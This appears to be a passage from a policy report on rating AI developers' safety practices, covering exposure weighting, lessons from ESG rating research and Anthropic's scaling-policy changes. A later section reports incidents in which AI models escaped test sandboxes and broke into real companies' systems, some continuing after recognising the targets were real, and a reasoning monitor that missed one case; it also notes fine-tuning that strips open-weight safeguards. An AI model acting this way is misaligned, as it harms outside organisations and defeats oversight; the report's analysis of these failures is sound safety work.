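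However, companies run most of these tests themselves, and Mistral, which has an F for risk assessment, has published little that a rater could use. If raters counted an untested ability as zero, a company could lower its weight by not testing. A rater should instead assume that an untested model is as dangerous as tested models of similar general ability.

The number of users matters much more for some dangers than for others. A chatbot that encourages self-harm does damage roughly in proportion to its audience, whereas a biological attack may need only one skilled user. A single weight for each company hides this difference. *The Missing Variable* (2025) quotes a version of the risk equation by Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, that multiplies probability, severity, exposure and vulnerability for each kind of hazardous event and adds up the results. A rater could likewise give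 each company separate weights for hacking, biological weapons and other dangers. *The Missing Variable* objects that even Hendrycks's equation leaves out socio-technical attributes, meaning how a system fits in with the people and organisations around it.

Autonomy should also raise the weight. A model that only answers questions can do damage only if a person acts on the answers, but an agent with access to a company's network can do damage by itself. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it counts as a systemic risk.

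A weight based only on customers would miss systems that a company has not released. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from testing. FLI found that outside testing of OpenAI's models finished only "after some period of broad internal use". SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's own use of a model, but *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI incident. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the hack.

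Military systems can have few users and still do great harm. FLI already grades military use as a current harm, so a rater would have to avoid counting it twice by basing the weight on what an army can do with the system and the score on the limits the company sets. Companies differ a lot on those limits. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, while xAI has committed to military deployment "without ideological constraints".

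### Open-weight models

The formula assumes that a company's safeguards stay in place, which is often false for open-weight models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), users have fine-tuned thousands of these models (trained them further on new examples) to disable their safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that even the best methods meant to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a model withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

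A rater could allow for this with one more number. Let d be the share of a developer's safeguards that survive release:

residual hazard = exposure weight × (1 − d × score / 4.3)

If a company runs its model on its own servers and keeps the weights secure, d is close to 1. If Mistral released everything openly and none of its safeguards survived, its residual hazard would rise only from 1.85 to 2, because its practices had removed little of the hazard. For a company with Anthropic's score and weight, the same release would raise residual hazard from 3.81 to 10. A good practice grade is therefore poor evidence of low residual hazard for an open-weight developer unless it reflects safeguards that last after release.

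Some safeguards do last. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing hazardous material from the training data, since users can't reactivate a capability the model never learned. But a user can still give the model the missing information through a search tool.

Open release should also increase the weight an index gives to a developer's practices. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They would judge it by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do after fine-tuning. Less skilled attackers also matter, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered model for anyone to download. Attackers won't build in their own controls, so Mistral's defence that its customers can do so holds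 only for careful customers.

If a company discovers a serious problem in a closed model, it can withdraw the model, which lowers the model's exposure weight. An open-weight developer can stop offering downloads, but existing copies remain, so a rater should keep counting old releases for as long as they are dangerous.

Tse and colleagues consider the marginal risk of an open release minimal when the model only offers what other models already provide cheaply, and they recommend lighter checks for releases well below the frontier. But they warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. Openness also has benefits that the weight does not count, such as letting defenders adapt the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

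A rater should not give every low-graded open-weight developer a low weight. Z.ai, for example, helped write Tse and colleagues' framework a few months after FLI had given it a D-. The company also let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights. In October the research organisation Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update (*Open-weight models*). A weight of 2 for hacking would clearly be too low for such a model.

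### Does weighting punish success?

A company that wins customers because its product is safer would get a higher weight and could end up with a higher residual hazard. Conversely, if enough users left Anthropic for Google DeepMind to shift 3 points of weight, Anthropic would look better because its residual hazard would fall from 3.81 to 2.67. But the total for the two companies would rise from 7.54 to 8.00, because Google DeepMind has the lower score.

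This is a serious objection to ranking companies by residual hazard or rewarding them for reducing it by any means. It is less serious if the rater publishes the score, which shows how careful the company is, separately from the weight, which shows how much depends on that care. Few people would think it unfair to inspect more planes at a large airline than at a small one, since the large airline has more passengers to protect.

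### Does it excuse careless small developers?

Mistral could use its low residual hazard as an excuse to put off improving, and its weight may not stay low. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for as easily. These figures describe the best open-weight models, so Mistral may be further behind. But if its weight reached 10 while its practices stayed the same, its residual hazard would be 9.23, about 2.4 times Anthropic's.

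A rater would do better to base the weights on the capability and scale of deployment a company is likely to have in a year than to update them whenever it releases a stronger model. A warning issued only then could come too late, because the company needs time to hire safety staff, learn to run difficult tests and give someone the authority to stop a release. For a company that is catching up quickly, the unweighted grade is already a useful warning.

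The weight should also measure danger in absolute terms. If a rater set it relative to the frontier, a company that stayed a year behind would always have the same low weight, even as its models became capable of much greater harm. The weight for a given capability should fall only if society's defences against it have improved. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once people have fixed those flaws.

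### Does capability count twice?

FLI's graders may already expect more of the leading developers. They object to racing towards recursive self-improvement partly because the leaders' systems are becoming so powerful. If that objection lowered Anthropic's grades, applying a high weight would penalise the company again for its systems' power.

The effect could be large enough to matter. Suppose the graders took 0.3 points off Anthropic's overall score because of how capable its systems are. Without that deduction, its score would be 2.96 and its residual hazard 3.12, well below Google DeepMind's 3.73. Outsiders can't tell from the published averages whether the graders made such a deduction. A rater who wanted to apply weights would have to tell the graders to judge each company's practices as if all the companies' systems were equally dangerous.

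Companies' own safety frameworks often require strong safeguards only above a capability threshold, so a developer with weaker models may lack a safeguard because it doesn't need it yet. An index with a fixed standard gives that developer a low grade, and giving its practices less weight partly corrects for this.

### FLI's single standard

FLI holds every company to the same standard, so nobody has to invent weights, a small company can't claim an exemption, and gaining users doesn't by itself change a company's grade from one edition to the next. But the grades don't show which company's failings are the most dangerous.

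Capability affects which companies get a grade, since FLI chooses them partly from a leaderboard, although it kept DeepSeek for one more edition when none of the company's models was in the top ten. In effect, a company has a weight of one if FLI includes it and zero if not, so a small difference in capability can decide its weight, as with a legal threshold. FLI could keep its single standard and add a separate column for exposure, which would let readers see both without having to accept a particular formula for combining them.

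Even accurate weights would not make practice grades measure net effect. Residual hazard describes a company's own systems and does not compare them with the systems its customers would otherwise use. It also leaves out acceleration. If competition from Anthropic led OpenAI to build a more dangerous model six months earlier, OpenAI's weight would rise and Anthropic's would stay at 10.

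## What ESG ratings show about practice scores and real-world outcomes

Weighting practice grades by exposure makes sense only if companies with better grades do less harm. Nobody can test that assumption on AI catastrophes, but researchers have tested a similar one on pollution. Rating agencies have scored companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance since the 1980s, and US regulators keep records of what many of the same companies emit, spill and pay in fines. When researchers compared the scores with these records, scores for past harm predicted later harm fairly well, but scores for good practices barely predicted it.

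### Whose risk an ESG rating measures

Investors buy ESG ratings to help them choose shares and bonds. By 2020, 3,038 investors with more than $100 trillion between them had promised to use ESG information in their decisions (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, *Aggregate Confusion*, 2022). In 2021, more than 160 providers sold ESG data, and the largest rater, MSCI, earned about 40% of what investors spent on it.

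MSCI's ESG ratings measure how well a company's finances would withstand environmental, social and governance problems, not how much harm the company does to the world. MSCI (2026) says it designed them for that "one purpose". High emissions therefore lower a company's rating only if they could become expensive, for instance because regulators may restrict them. A company that pollutes heavily can still score well if the pollution will never cost it money.

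In 2021, reporters at Bloomberg, whose parent company also sells ESG ratings, reviewed MSCI's reasons for 155 ESG rating upgrades. MSCI had given these upgrades to companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, between January 2020 and June 2021. It cited a cut in total emissions as a key reason for only one of them. Environmental factors made up 26% of the reasons, and most of those concerned whether a company had enough water for its own operations, not whether the communities around its plants did. For other upgrades, MSCI cited an annual staff survey, a business ethics policy or a plan to protect whistleblowers.

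As many as half of the companies in the analysis moved up in MSCI's ratings because MSCI changed its method, according to Ilango (2023). Some may not have needed to do anything to get a higher rating.

MSCI does not dispute Bloomberg's account of what it measures, and the ratings may work well for an investor who only wants to avoid losses. But MSCI also marketed them as a way to "build better portfolios for a better world", as Bloomberg pointed out in a later article about banks. JPMorgan, for example, had underwritten more bonds for fossil-fuel companies than any other US bank since the 2015 Paris Agreement. It had also underwritten the most green bonds, for which MSCI's analysts gave credit.

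### Tesla out, ExxonMobil in

In May 2022, S&P Dow Jones Indices announced that it had dropped Tesla, the world's largest maker of electric cars, from its S&P 500 ESG Index. It kept ExxonMobil, which was one of the ten largest of the index's 308 members, according to Fox Business' *Tesla removed from S&P 500's ESG index; Musk responds*. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, responded that "ESG is a scam" (Fortune, 2022).

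The result follows from how S&P builds the index. Dorn (2022), explaining the changes for S&P, wrote that the index keeps roughly the same mix of industries as the ordinary S&P 500 while improving on its overall sustainability. It therefore has to include some oil companies. S&P compares ExxonMobil with other energy companies and Tesla with other carmakers. Tesla's score had slipped only slightly from 22 the year before, but the average for other carmakers had risen. The Bangkok Post's *Musk's Tesla removed from S&P 500 ESG Index* explained that this left Tesla in the bottom quarter, which the index's rules exclude.

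S&P gave Tesla a low score for both missing paperwork and alleged harm. Tesla lost marks over low-carbon energy and its codes of business conduct, and for disclosing less than its peers, according to Reuters' *Tesla Removed From S&P 500 ESG Index, Prompting Musk Pushback*. S&P also cited claims of racial discrimination at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, and the company's handling of a federal investigation into crashes involving its Autopilot system.

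The decision was defensible on its own terms. An S&P representative told reporters that the list was "not a ranking of best companies by ESG score" (International Business Times), so S&P never claimed that ExxonMobil was greener than Tesla. But S&P graded how Tesla ran itself, and none of the reasons for its decision concerned the petrol cars that Tesla's electric cars replace. Replacing those cars is the main reason to think that the company helps the climate.

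A change in membership can also be weak evidence of a change in the company. When Tesla joined the index in 2021, S&P Global acknowledged that the index's method might explain Tesla's entry as much as any improvement at the company.

### Why six raters disagree

Berg and colleagues compared the scores that six ESG raters gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The average correlation between two raters was 0.54, and individual pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Some sources still cite 0.61, which comes from an earlier version of the paper. Credit ratings from different agencies, by comparison, correlate at about 0.99. With ESG ratings, one agency could rank a company in the top tenth while another rated it below average. The raters agreed least about governance, where the average correlation was 0.30.

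To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 of the raters' indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and labour practices. They then approximated each rating as a weighted sum of its category scores:

rating ≈ w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here c is a company's score in a category and w is the weight the rater appears to give that category. With these formulas they could recalculate two ratings using only the categories both raters cover and the same weights for both. Any difference that remained had to come from how the raters measured the same thing. Averaged over all pairs of raters, the disagreement split as follows:

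- **Measurement, 56%.** Two raters assess the same category with different indicators. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- **Scope, 38%.** One rater covers a category, such as lobbying, that the other leaves out.
- **Weight, 6%.** Two raters give the same category different importance.

The exact shares vary with the version of the paper and the method used. MIT Sloan, the business school where some of this research took place, reported figures from an earlier version: 50.1% for measurement, 36.7% for scope and 13.2% for weight. An alternative method in the published paper makes scope as important as measurement. Weight is the smallest source of disagreement in every case, although how much each category should count is the easiest question to argue about in public.

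AI ratings probably differ more in scope than in measurement, since the raters cover different things and FLI borrows some of SaferAI's evidence.

MSCI is the exception to the general pattern. Differences in scope account for 68% of its disagreement with other raters, mainly because only MSCI has separate scores for how relevant each issue is to a particular company. These scores work somewhat like an exposure weight, but for the company's exposure rather than the public's. If one AI rater started weighting by capability and reach, its results would probably diverge from other raters' results in the same way.

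Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that gives a company a good mark in one category tends to give it good marks in others. This explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, even after the researchers allowed for the company and category being scored. One possible cause is that analysts specialise in particular companies, so a favourable overall impression affects every mark. Another is that some agencies won't give a company a good mark if it leaves the relevant question on a questionnaire blank, however well it performs.

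FLI assigns its graders to domains, so each grader compares all the companies on one subject. This should help with the first cause, but it does not remove the problem, because a grader who already thinks of Anthropic as careful or reckless can carry that opinion into any domain.

### Scores compared with pollution, fines and spills

When raters disagree, they can't all be right, but the disagreement doesn't show whether any of them can identify harmful companies. In *How Well do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007) tested whether one rater, KLD (now part of MSCI), could do so. They studied 588 US companies that KLD had rated at least once between 1991 and 2003. KLD gave yes-or-no marks for seven environmental "strengths", such as recycling and pollution prevention, and seven "concerns", such as substantial emissions and regulatory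 problems. The researchers compared these marks with government data on toxic emissions, penalties and spills.

Of the 31 companies in the top 3% for total emissions, KLD had flagged 81% for substantial emissions. It did worse when the researchers adjusted for company size. Of the 32 companies that emitted the most per dollar of sales, it had flagged 53%, and of the 35 that paid the most in penalties per dollar of sales, it had flagged 49% for regulatory problems. An investor with access to the public records could have found the companies KLD missed.

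Concerns also predicted records that became public about two years after the rating. The table shows the change in those records associated with one additional concern, among companies of similar size in the same industry.

| Outcome | One more concern | One more concern, allowing for the company's past record |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | 69% higher | 50% higher |
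| Penalties per year (average 1.06) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill (average 14.0%) | 16.6% | 16.1% |

The right-hand column is the better test of a rater because heavy polluters usually go on polluting, so anyone could forecast emissions fairly well from old records alone. This persistence accounts for most of the apparent effect on emissions, though the concerns still added some information beyond those records.

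The number of strengths in a company's rating had no large or statistically significant relationship with its later emissions, penalties or spills, although one of the seven strengths, communications, was associated with lower penalties. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns, with a correlation of 0.25.

Most of FLI's indicators resemble KLD's strengths because they give credit for policies, tests and disclosures. FLI's new indicator for major safety incidents is closer to one of KLD's concerns. The KLD results suggest that a developer's record of incidents would be a better guide to frequent harms than an additional policy would. The results are less helpful for catastrophes, which are too rare to leave a useful record.

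### Good processes and bad outcomes

In *Triangulating Environmental Performance*, Delmas, Etzion and Nairn-Birch asked whether environmental ratings measure one thing or several. They applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many measurements, to three raters' data on 475 large US companies from 2004 to 2007. Two dimensions, process and outcomes, accounted for about 80% of the variation. The process dimension covered the company strengths listed by KLD and scores for reporting and resource efficiency from the Swiss firm SAM. The outcomes dimension covered the concerns KLD listed and the data company Trucost's dollar estimate of the environmental damage each company caused.

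The 80% figure doesn't by itself show that good processes fail to produce good outcomes, because the main version of the method forces the two dimensions to be uncorrelated. In the original scores, which are more revealing, companies with better practice scores tended to do more damage. Trucost's damage estimate had a correlation of +0.32 with SAM's reporting score and +0.23 with KLD's strengths score.

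Company size probably explains much of this. Large companies pollute more in total and can afford more people to write environmental reports, so the correlations don't show that good processes cause pollution. But an investor who took a good process score as a sign of low damage would have been misled.

Investors seemed to value process. A company that scored one standard deviation higher on process had a market value about 6% higher relative to the cost of replacing its assets, while outcomes had no significant link with market value. Delmas and colleagues suggest this may be because processes are easier to communicate and easier for raters to use.

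Delmas and Doctori-Blass showed in *Measuring corporate environmental performance* that companies' ratings vary significantly depending on whether an investor screens them on toxic releases and legal compliance or on the quality of their environmental policies.

### What ESG funds hold

Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal studied US mutual funds that called themselves ESG funds between 2010 and 2018. They compared the companies in these funds with those in other funds that the same financial institutions ran in the same years, so differences in institutions' skill at choosing shares can't explain the results. The companies in the ESG funds had significantly more violations of labour and environmental laws, paid more in fines, and emitted more carbon, both in total and per dollar of revenue.

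These companies were more likely to disclose their emissions voluntarily, which helps explain why the funds bought them. According to ScioWire's summary of the study, *Do esg funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, ESG scores rose with the quantity of voluntary disclosure but did not correlate with compliance records or actual emissions. The legal violations are the stronger evidence, because regulators record them whether or not a company discloses anything. Emissions figures are less complete, and a company that doesn't disclose its emissions may look cleaner than it is.

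For climate change, the future path of emissions matters as well as their level. In *Limits to Private Climate Change Mitigation*, Elmalt, Igan and Kirti (2021) found that among the world's largest emitters, companies with better ESG scores had somewhat slower growth in emissions. The link shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they compared only companies in the same country, or the same company at different times. A rise in a company's score was therefore not a reliable sign that its emissions growth had slowed. The researchers' explanation is that scores tend to reflect what companies say they do or will do.

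The result weakens a common argument for ESG investing. As VoxEU describes it, if companies that cut emissions got higher scores, they would attract money from ESG investors and could borrow more cheaply, while dirty companies would pay more. This works only if the scores track emissions and polluters respond to higher financing costs by cutting their emissions.

### Useless practices or bad measurements?

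Practice scores may predict harm poorly because the practices do little to prevent it, or because raters measure the practices badly. Random errors in a score push its correlation with harm towards zero, so a practice that prevents harm can look ineffective if raters can't tell which companies follow it.

In *The Signal in the Noise*, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) estimate that errors of this kind, which they call noise, make up more than 60% of an ESG score. When they filtered the noise out of one rater's scores using scores from up to seven others, the estimated relationship between ESG performance and share returns more than doubled. They conclude that ESG ratings contain real information and that investors should not abandon them.

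This is a fair defence of the ratings as a tool for investors, but it tests them against share returns, not harm. Even if a company's real practices matter a great deal, a reader would learn little about them from a single published score.

Researchers have questioned whether MSCI's published grades follow its own method. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) describes how Florian Berg and three co-authors reconstructed the scores of about 16,000 companies a year from 2014 to 2022, as they stood before MSCI's review committees adjusted them. The published scores clustered just short of the boundaries between letter grades, but the reconstructed scores did not. Berg and his co-authors infer that the committees often stopped companies from crossing a boundary, perhaps to spare investors the expense of rebalancing their portfolios.

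MSCI rejects this. It says the researchers could not fully reproduce its scoring, and that its current scores for roughly 9,000 companies and other issuers show no systematic bunching near the boundaries. It also says it found and corrected past cases of such bunching, which concedes part of the researchers' claim.

MSCI and the researchers also draw opposite conclusions from similar figures. MSCI says that at least 25% of its ratings change each year, which it considers too many for a rater that suppresses changes. The researchers found that 24.3% of committee reviews led to a new letter grade, which they considered strikingly few. Neither figure shows whether MSCI suppresses changes unless we also know how many grades would have changed under its published rules.

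FLI has no investors with portfolios to adjust. Anthropic's last three scores were all just below the boundary for a B-, but three scores from one company are far too few to suggest a pattern. Graders who each mark only some domains would also find it hard to steer the total score.

### Attempts to fix ESG ratings

One proposed remedy is to give a company two scores, one for the risks to its finances and one for its effect on the world. An investor could then see that an oil company is both financially secure and very harmful. An article in OMFIF's *SPI Journal, Autumn 2023* (2023) calls for data providers to offer "climate impact-oriented scores" of this kind.

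Impact-weighted accounts put a price on a company's effects and set them against its profits. Harvard Business School has run a project to develop such accounts since 2019. Trucost's estimates apply the same idea to environmental damage. Among the companies in Delmas and colleagues' financial analysis, the estimates averaged $665 million a year and ranged from about $1 million to more than $13 billion, differences far too large for a letter grade to express.

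The prices depend on data that are often missing. Berg, Jay and colleagues report that Trucost estimated about 80% of its figures for companies' direct emissions and purchased energy, and about 95% of those for supply chains and other indirect emissions.

Even perfect data would not settle who is responsible for emissions. Berg, Jay and colleagues imagine a small town in Oregon that gets all its electricity from a hydroelectric plant running at full capacity. Amazon builds a data centre nearby and pays extra for the plant's entire output, so the town has to buy coal power from the grid. Under current accounting practice, Amazon reports zero emissions for the site and the coal emissions are attributed to the town. But without Amazon the town would still be using hydropower, so Amazon caused the extra emissions.

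An AI developer's acceleration can disappear from its record in the same way, because the added danger shows up in its rivals' systems.

Since July 2026, EU Regulation 2024/3005 has required ESG raters that operate in the EU to get authorisation or another form of approval and to publish information about their methods. They must also state whether a rating assesses financial risk, the company's impact on the world or both. Raters can still choose their own methods. It is too early to know whether ratings have improved.

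Berg, Jay and colleagues recommended a similar division of labour in 2023. They wanted regulators to standardise company disclosures and make raters explain their methods, but not to standardise the ratings, because that would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. For AI, this suggests that a common format for reporting incidents and test results would be more useful than a single official safety score.

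### Where the comparison with AI ratings holds

ESG ratings and AI safety indices are most alike in their reliance on disclosure. Companies could raise their ESG scores by publishing more, but those that did so did not reliably pollute less or break fewer laws. AI raters also depend mainly on what companies publish, although FLI is partly protected from this problem because it uses outside tests and asks experts to judge the quality of the evidence.

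In both fields, averaging lets a company offset a lower score in one area with a higher score in another. Berg, Jay and colleagues give the example of a company that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ people, for an average of 40. It could treat women worse and LGBTQ+ people slightly better and keep the same average. With most ESG ratings, one could calculate how much more carbon a company could emit without lowering its score if it added a woman to its board. FLI's plain average allows the same kind of trade-off between its domains.

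ExxonMobil could stay in S&P's index because S&P compared it with other energy companies, and Anthropic's first place is similarly relative to other AI developers. But FLI grades developers against a fixed standard. If every developer became more careless at the same pace, a purely relative rating would not change, while FLI's grades should all fall.

### Where it breaks down

FLI aims to measure the danger that companies pose to society, so Bloomberg's main criticism of MSCI does not apply to it. An AI company can't improve its FLI grade by showing that a catastrophe would leave its profits intact. ESG scores may have a poor record partly because some raters were never trying to measure harm, and to that extent the studies understate what an AI index can do. However, KLD did set out to rate social and environmental performance, and its ratings of companies' strengths still did not predict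 pollution.

Practices may also be more strongly linked to outcomes in AI. A factory's emissions depend heavily on what it makes and which fuel it burns, and a recycling policy changes neither. Tests for dangerous abilities and controls on who can use a model address the harm they are supposed to prevent much more directly. This argument is not yet supported by data like those Chatterji and colleagues had.

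Those data exist because people can count emissions in tonnes and fines in dollars. Berg (2025) observes that ESG ratings as a whole lack the single measurable outcome that credit ratings have, since a borrower either repays or defaults. Catastrophic AI risk lacks even a good partial measure comparable to toxic emissions. Researchers could look up what the factories released, which let them discover that KLD's strengths predicted almost nothing. The same fault in an AI index could go unnoticed for years.

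A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever company emits it, so adding up every company's emissions gives a meaningful total. The risks from AI developers are harder to add up because each developer's work affects the others.

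## Whether good grades have gone with safer conduct among AI developers

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause AI development unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) raised the company's grades in the next edition of its index, from C+ to B- for safety frameworks and from D to D+ for existential safety. This is the clearest available case of a developer weakening a central safety promise while its grades improved. The incidents that companies disclosed later in 2026 offer another test, but they are harder to interpret because a company that looks for incidents and publishes them will seem to have more.

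### What Anthropic promised before and after

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. More capable models required stronger safeguards. If a model needed a level of security that Anthropic had not yet reached, the company would pause training of any new model at least as capable as that one.

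In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It now promises to delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic has a clear lead. It will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
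- Every competitor at the same level has strong safety measures. Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Both promises apply only to models that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to skip precautions is likely to be strongest. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but it has not promised to do so.

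Anthropic's main reason was that a careful company that pauses alone may only let careless ones set the pace. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Governments had also acted slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

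The timing leaves room for a less generous explanation, which is that Anthropic dropped a threshold because it expected its models to cross it soon. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it adopted version 3.0, which has no such threshold. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which addresses some of what the written case would have covered.

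### How much the old pledge was worth

The old pledge had an exception. From October 2024, a footnote in the policy allowed Anthropic to require weaker safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and that an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it would break. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will use the policy update as an excuse. They still came to see the update more favourably, because Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular reports on its models' risks.

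Some evidence suggests that firm promises changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic says it developed better filters for blocking dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons in order to comply with its own policy, and that it activated those safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that weaker promises could lead to weaker safeguards later, even if nothing changed immediately.

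Three other leading developers also retreated. OpenAI made its requirements depend partly on what competitors do. Google DeepMind and Meta had both pledged to pause unilaterally, and Sabina Nong, who led FLI's evidence-gathering, told Krishan that they "voided those commitments entirely". The four companies' average overall score rose slightly between the two editions, from 2.04 to 2.07.

### Why Anthropic's grade could rise

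FLI's graders condemned Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge and told the company to reverse it. But the domain also covers how a company identifies, analyses and manages risk, and the graders judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies'. They credited its definitions, thresholds and threat analysis, its senior officer responsible for the policy, and its provisions for outside review. Version 2.2 of the framework already had the officer and a yearly outside check on whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Version 3.0 added outside review of the company's risk reports.

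The rise may also be partly an artefact. The panel had changed since the previous edition, and the evidence now included more background on state laws. If FLI rounds domain scores down, a rise from just below 2.7 to just above it would turn a C+ into a B-. A more generous new grader could even raise the average when the returning graders had lowered their grades. Nobody outside FLI can check this without the individual grades.

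The change of grade is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's framework improved. It is more informative that the grade did not fall. If the old pledge was worth a lot, losing it should have lowered the grade unless the new reports and reviews compensated. If it was worth little, Anthropic may have received too much credit for it in earlier editions. Either way, the graders were mostly judging a document, since the old policy had never required Anthropic to pause while its rivals carried on.

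### Break-ins during safety tests

The incidents of 2026 are closer to a test of conduct. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during exercises in which a model must hack into a simulated target to find secret information. An outside partner had built the tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open.

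- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and continued after recognising that the company was real.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran the case from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking.
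- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as it learned more. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the cases known at the time as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September the company had concluded that the models were misaligned, in that they had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. A rater who relied on the July report would therefore have seen an account more favourable to Anthropic than its later one.

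FLI's graders credited Anthropic with solid tests for misalignment, but Anthropic says its checks before release gave no sign of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

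A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning also failed when Anthropic tried it on the old records. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked the three cases that Anthropic studied in depth, but Anthropic had left such filters off because the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do without them.

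FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The January break-in and at least one other, in April, had already happened by then, but neither Anthropic nor FLI knew about them. The graders can't be blamed for missing them, but this does show that a developer can lead the index while its models break into other companies' systems without anyone noticing.

Anthropic's conduct after the discovery was more consistent with its high grade for information sharing. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of a problem, notified the affected organisations, published the transcript of the most serious case and gave METR access for an independent investigation. Good grades may therefore predict how a company responds to a failure better than they predict whether it will have one.

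Other leading developers had similar cases. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment and reach Hugging Face. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed break-ins by its own model, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case involving Mythos 5, which this time had been deliberately given internet access.

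The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Anthropic's cases are a problem in the supply chain for tests, since one partner built all four exercises. That helps explain how the models reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had identified as real.

### Harms outside the laboratory

FLI's graders also considered harm to the public. These are their grades for current harms and the main incidents they cited:

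| Company | Grade | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | A reported link to the school strike in Minab |
| OpenAI | C | A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, whose family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time |
| Google DeepMind | C | Lawsuits over deaths and self-harm in connection with the chatbot service Character.ai |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | AI agents acting without permission |
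| Meta | D- | A $375 million jury finding on children's safety, and sexual companion chatbots |
| xAI | F | Reported mass generation of sexual images of children, and of fake nude images of real people |

The companies with the worst incidents have the lowest grades here, but this doesn't show that the index predicts harm, because the graders took those incidents into account. Several of the incidents are also unproven allegations. A fair test would be to check whether grades based only on policies and tests predicted incidents that came to light afterwards, as researchers have done with ESG ratings and pollution. Grades also depend heavily on other evidence. Mistral received an F and DeepSeek a D-, and the graders' published comments on them concern poor results on safety benchmarks rather than incidents of this kind.

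### Policies and track records

Whistleblowing is the area where FLI compares policy with practice most directly. Besides Anthropic and OpenAI, which have published their policies, Meta and Google DeepMind have shared some details of theirs or published related procedures. For three of these four companies, the graders found that the track record was inconsistent with the policy:

- Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company was actively enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism of it.
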